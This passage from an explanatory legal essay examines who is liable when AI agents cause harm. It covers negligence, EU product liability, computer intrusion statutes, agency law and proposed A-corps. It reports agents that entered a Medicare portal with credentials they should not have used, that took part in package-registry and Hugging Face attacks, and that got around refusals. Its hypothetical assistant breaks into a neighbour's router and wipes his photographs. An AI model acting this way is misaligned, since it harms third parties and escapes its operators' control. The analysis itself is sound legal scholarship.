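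Cruise met officials the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise's staff intended to rely on the video to show what had happened and did not point out the dragging. Poor internet connections kept some of the officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

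California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In 2024 the company agreed to pay US$112,500 to the state's utilities commission and US$1.5 million to the federal regulator. It also agreed to a criminal fine of US$500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told or failed to tell officials. The total, about US$2.1 million, was small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

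Cruise's reports described the first part of the event but omitted the action its software then selected. The regulator most needed to know about that action, because every other Cruise car ran similar software and might have done the same. Cruise showed officials a video, but that was not an adequate substitute for telling them what was in it.

OpenAI's first account to Services Australia was also incomplete because it did not mention the access to credentials, but there is no public evidence that the company knew this. OpenAI sent the account to an agency's address for security tip-offs, whereas Cruise was filing a report that federal rules required. Regulators find it much easier to punish an omission when a rule already sets out what the report must contain.

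### Carelessness and foreseeability

Someone who wants compensation will usually consider a negligence claim first. Such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, according to Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official who spoke at a discussion in Washington (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

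If Services Australia sued OpenAI, it could argue that the missing safeguards were a failure to take precautions. Causation would also be fairly easy to show, because the agent could not have reached the portal without the internet access OpenAI gave it. The injury would be harder to establish. The agency lost staff time and the use of an ageing website, and courts in common-law countries are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Courts can also reduce damages if the claimant was careless, so the portal's weak security might count against the agency.

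Foreseeability affects whether there was a duty and how far it extends. Courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. A developer could similarly be liable for an unauthorised entry that it should have expected, even if the agent's method was new.

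An earlier incident may affect what OpenAI should have expected in June. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers have linked OpenAI agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the researchers are right, and better monitoring would have revealed the attack at the time, the company could have had a warning a month before the Medicare entry.

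Other parties may also have been careless. A British legal commentary on Mondaq about the Hugging Face break-in discusses whether the developer built adequate safeguards, whether the tester used a secure environment, and whether anyone else left systems or credentials exposed. According to the commentary, the answer will probably depend on who had control and what risk they could reasonably have foreseen.

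### Defective products

In a product liability claim, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under that principle, the maker of Matthias's robot dog could not avoid liability just because the dog had taught itself to gallop.

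The directive also helps claimants who can't find out how a product works. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

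This could give an injured person access to an agent's trace. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they did not use professionally, so an agency such as Services Australia could not sue under the directive. The Medicare agent would also be hard to describe as a product on the market, since OpenAI had not released the model.

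The manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. The European Commission proposed a companion law on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

American courts are moving in the same direction, though less systematically. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case cited by Dickinson Wright. The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

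### Break-ins that nobody intended

Laws against computer intrusion seem to fit the Medicare entry best, but most of them require intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least US$5,000. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to intentionally access restricted data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says that nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a person.

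A prosecutor might still look for fault in the company as a whole. Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A culture of testing agents on the open internet without watching them might count, but a prosecutor would have to show that it encouraged or tolerated unauthorised access, not just that supervision was poor. Keith's panellists warned against inferring criminal intent from an agent's unlawful act alone, but noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes.

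Intent is easier to prove if a company learns that its agent gets around refusals and then runs the agent again under the same conditions, because the company can no longer claim ignorance. The same may be true of a goal setter who takes care not to find out, since American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test some of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the claim and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. Those measures are relevant to how it behaves now but are little evidence of what it knew in June. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop OpenAI developing new models without safety measures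 that a third party has approved. His claim relies on consumer protection law, which doesn't require him to show that anyone intended a break-in.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would judge the people and companies behind these programs by whether they took reasonable care, not by what anyone intended. This standard works well for compensation but is harder to justify for criminal punishment, which usually requires more than carelessness.

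### Forbidden means and the employer's purpose

Employers have long been open to liability for harm their employees cause while doing their jobs in ways the employer did not choose. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, which overturned. His employer had forbidden its drivers to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver had been trying to win passengers for the company. Similarly, under American law, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

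The Medicare entry would have been well within a human researcher's job by this test, since it served the task OpenAI had set. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, which Raji and Bashir include in their review, uses agency law and theory to analyse this kind of delegation to AI, where the principal knows less than the agent and gives it discretion over how to act. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that makes decisions too quickly and obscurely for people to follow.

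But Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an employee. The firm's conclusion that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does" goes too far, because people are often not liable for harm done with a tool they used carefully. In one of the firm's main examples, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers, but it also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make them accurate.

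The comparison with employees is also difficult because an employer is normally liable for a wrong the employee has committed, and many wrongs depend on what the employee intended or should have known. If the law does not treat software as capable of committing a wrong, the user has nothing to be liable for under this rule. A court could hold the user to the standard that would apply if a person had done the same thing, but that would extend the existing rule.

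Under agency law, a principal can also become liable after the fact by ratifying an act, which roughly means knowingly accepting it as done on its behalf. If OpenAI had learned how its agent got the spending figure and then published the figure, Services Australia could have argued by analogy that the company had ratified the break-in.

### Who carries the burden

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance who is responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this by requiring each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how it drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. This directly addresses the moral crumple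 zone, because the person becomes responsible for the driving only after a fair chance to take control. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

Under an earlier British law, the car's own insurer pays the victim first, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Keith's panel also discussed mandatory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the system for American nuclear power. Such insurance is hard to price because the technology changes quickly and systems from different companies may share a weakness, which could lead to many claims at once.

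California's AB 316 is much narrower. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The law removes one defense without creating a new form of liability. A company that would have blamed the AI's autonomy will probably argue instead that it could not have foreseen the harm.

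Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a broader bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when agents hack something. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate bill despite the similar name, and its "AGENT" stands for "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer". Warner introduced it on the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

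But some vendors are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which of the two companies ultimately pays, but it can't bind a third party harmed by the agent. It also puts the cost on a customer who may control the agent's task and access but knows little about how the model behaves.

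| Approach | Who has to answer | What they can still argue | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company, while the car drives itself | That the person in the seat ignored a proper request to take over | Passed in 2024; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | Any developer, modifier or user whom the victim sues | Causation, foreseeability and other people's fault | In force since 1 January 2026 |
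| AI Agent Accountability Act | Builders of agents and businesses that run them | Depends on the final text | A bill, not yet law in November |
| Vendor terms | The business customer | Whatever the contract and local law allow | In use |
| A-corps | The company the agents run; its human owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm | Ordinary defences | An academic proposal |

### Making the agents pay

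*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) introduces algorithmic corporations, or A-corps. It argues that holding people liable will never be enough, because even careful people can't predict or watch everything their agents do. It compares holding only people liable to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee went on a killing spree, but not the employee.

Before a court can penalise an agent, it has to know which agent it is dealing with. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals so that a penalty falls on whatever did the harm. Thick identity is difficult to establish because software can copy itself, merge and disappear.

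Arbel and colleagues propose a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each action on its behalf needs a digital certificate that can be traced to the owners, which provides thin identity. The company also owns the money and computing power that the agents need for their goals. Paying damages would leave the agents with fewer resources, so they have a reason to take precautions and to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Companies whose agents have conflicting goals would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as single agents that respond to the threat of liability, which would provide thick identity.

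The certificate would work well for contracts, because an agent without a certificate could not make a binding deal. But an agent does not need legal recognition to carry out a break-in, and one trying to hide would have good reason to leave the certificate out. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discuss legal mandates, including controls on access to computing power.

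The incentive is also weakest for the greatest harms, because a company with US$10,000 loses no more by causing US$10 million of damage than by causing US$10,000. Regulators would therefore also have to require insurance or a minimum level of capital. An agent that exists only for one afternoon's task may not respond to the company's future losses at all. For now, the thin half of the proposal is more useful, because a victim has to find the humans behind an agent under any of the approaches in the table.

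### One agent and one neighbour

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story about a user who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up her internet connection. Software agents then use default passwords to route her traffic through nearby networks, including a defence contractor's, and three months later the FBI comes to her door.

In a simpler version, Ines buys a newly released assistant in early 2027 and asks it to fix her slow internet. It uses the factory password to log in to the router of her neighbour, Paul, changes the settings and accidentally wipes his family photographs from a drive. The table shows how the rules would apply if Ines and Paul lived in Graz, Austria, or Sacramento, California. The last column lists questions that no court appears to have decided.

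| Rule | How it applies | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to the logic (Graz) | The assistant used Paul's network without assessing him, so he probably can't demand its reasons | Whether choosing whose network to use can count as a decision about that person |
| AI Act incident report (Graz) | A home internet assistant is not on the high-risk list | How serious one household's loss must be before the developer of the underlying model has to report it |
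| Negligence (both) | Ines had little reason to expect this; the developer may have had more | Whether break-ins by other companies' agents are enough to make this one foreseeable |
| Product Liability Directive (Graz) | Paul is an individual and lost personal data, so he can claim against the manufacturer | Whether software is defective if it harms a stranger while doing what its user asked |
| Computer intrusion (Sacramento) | Neither Ines nor the developer meant to enter Paul's router | Whether a developer "intends" an entry if it knows that its agents sometimes do this |
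| Agency law (Sacramento) | The assistant is legally Ines's tool | Whether a user is liable, as an employer would be, for means she did not choose |
| AB 316 (Sacramento) | Neither Ines nor the developer can plead that the assistant acted autonomously | How far a plea that its choice was unforeseeable can do the same work |

A negligence claim against Ines would be weak in either city, because she set an ordinary goal and had no warning. The claim would be stronger if the assistant had asked whether it could use "a nearby network" and she had agreed without asking whose it was.

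Paul's best claim is against the manufacturer, especially in Graz. He would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and if he made a plausible case, the court could order the manufacturer to disclose its records of what the assistant did. In Sacramento he could request the same records during the ordinary pre-trial exchange of evidence. In either city, if the manufacturer had kept the trace, he would probably learn more about why the assistant chose his router by suing over his photographs than by asking for an explanation.
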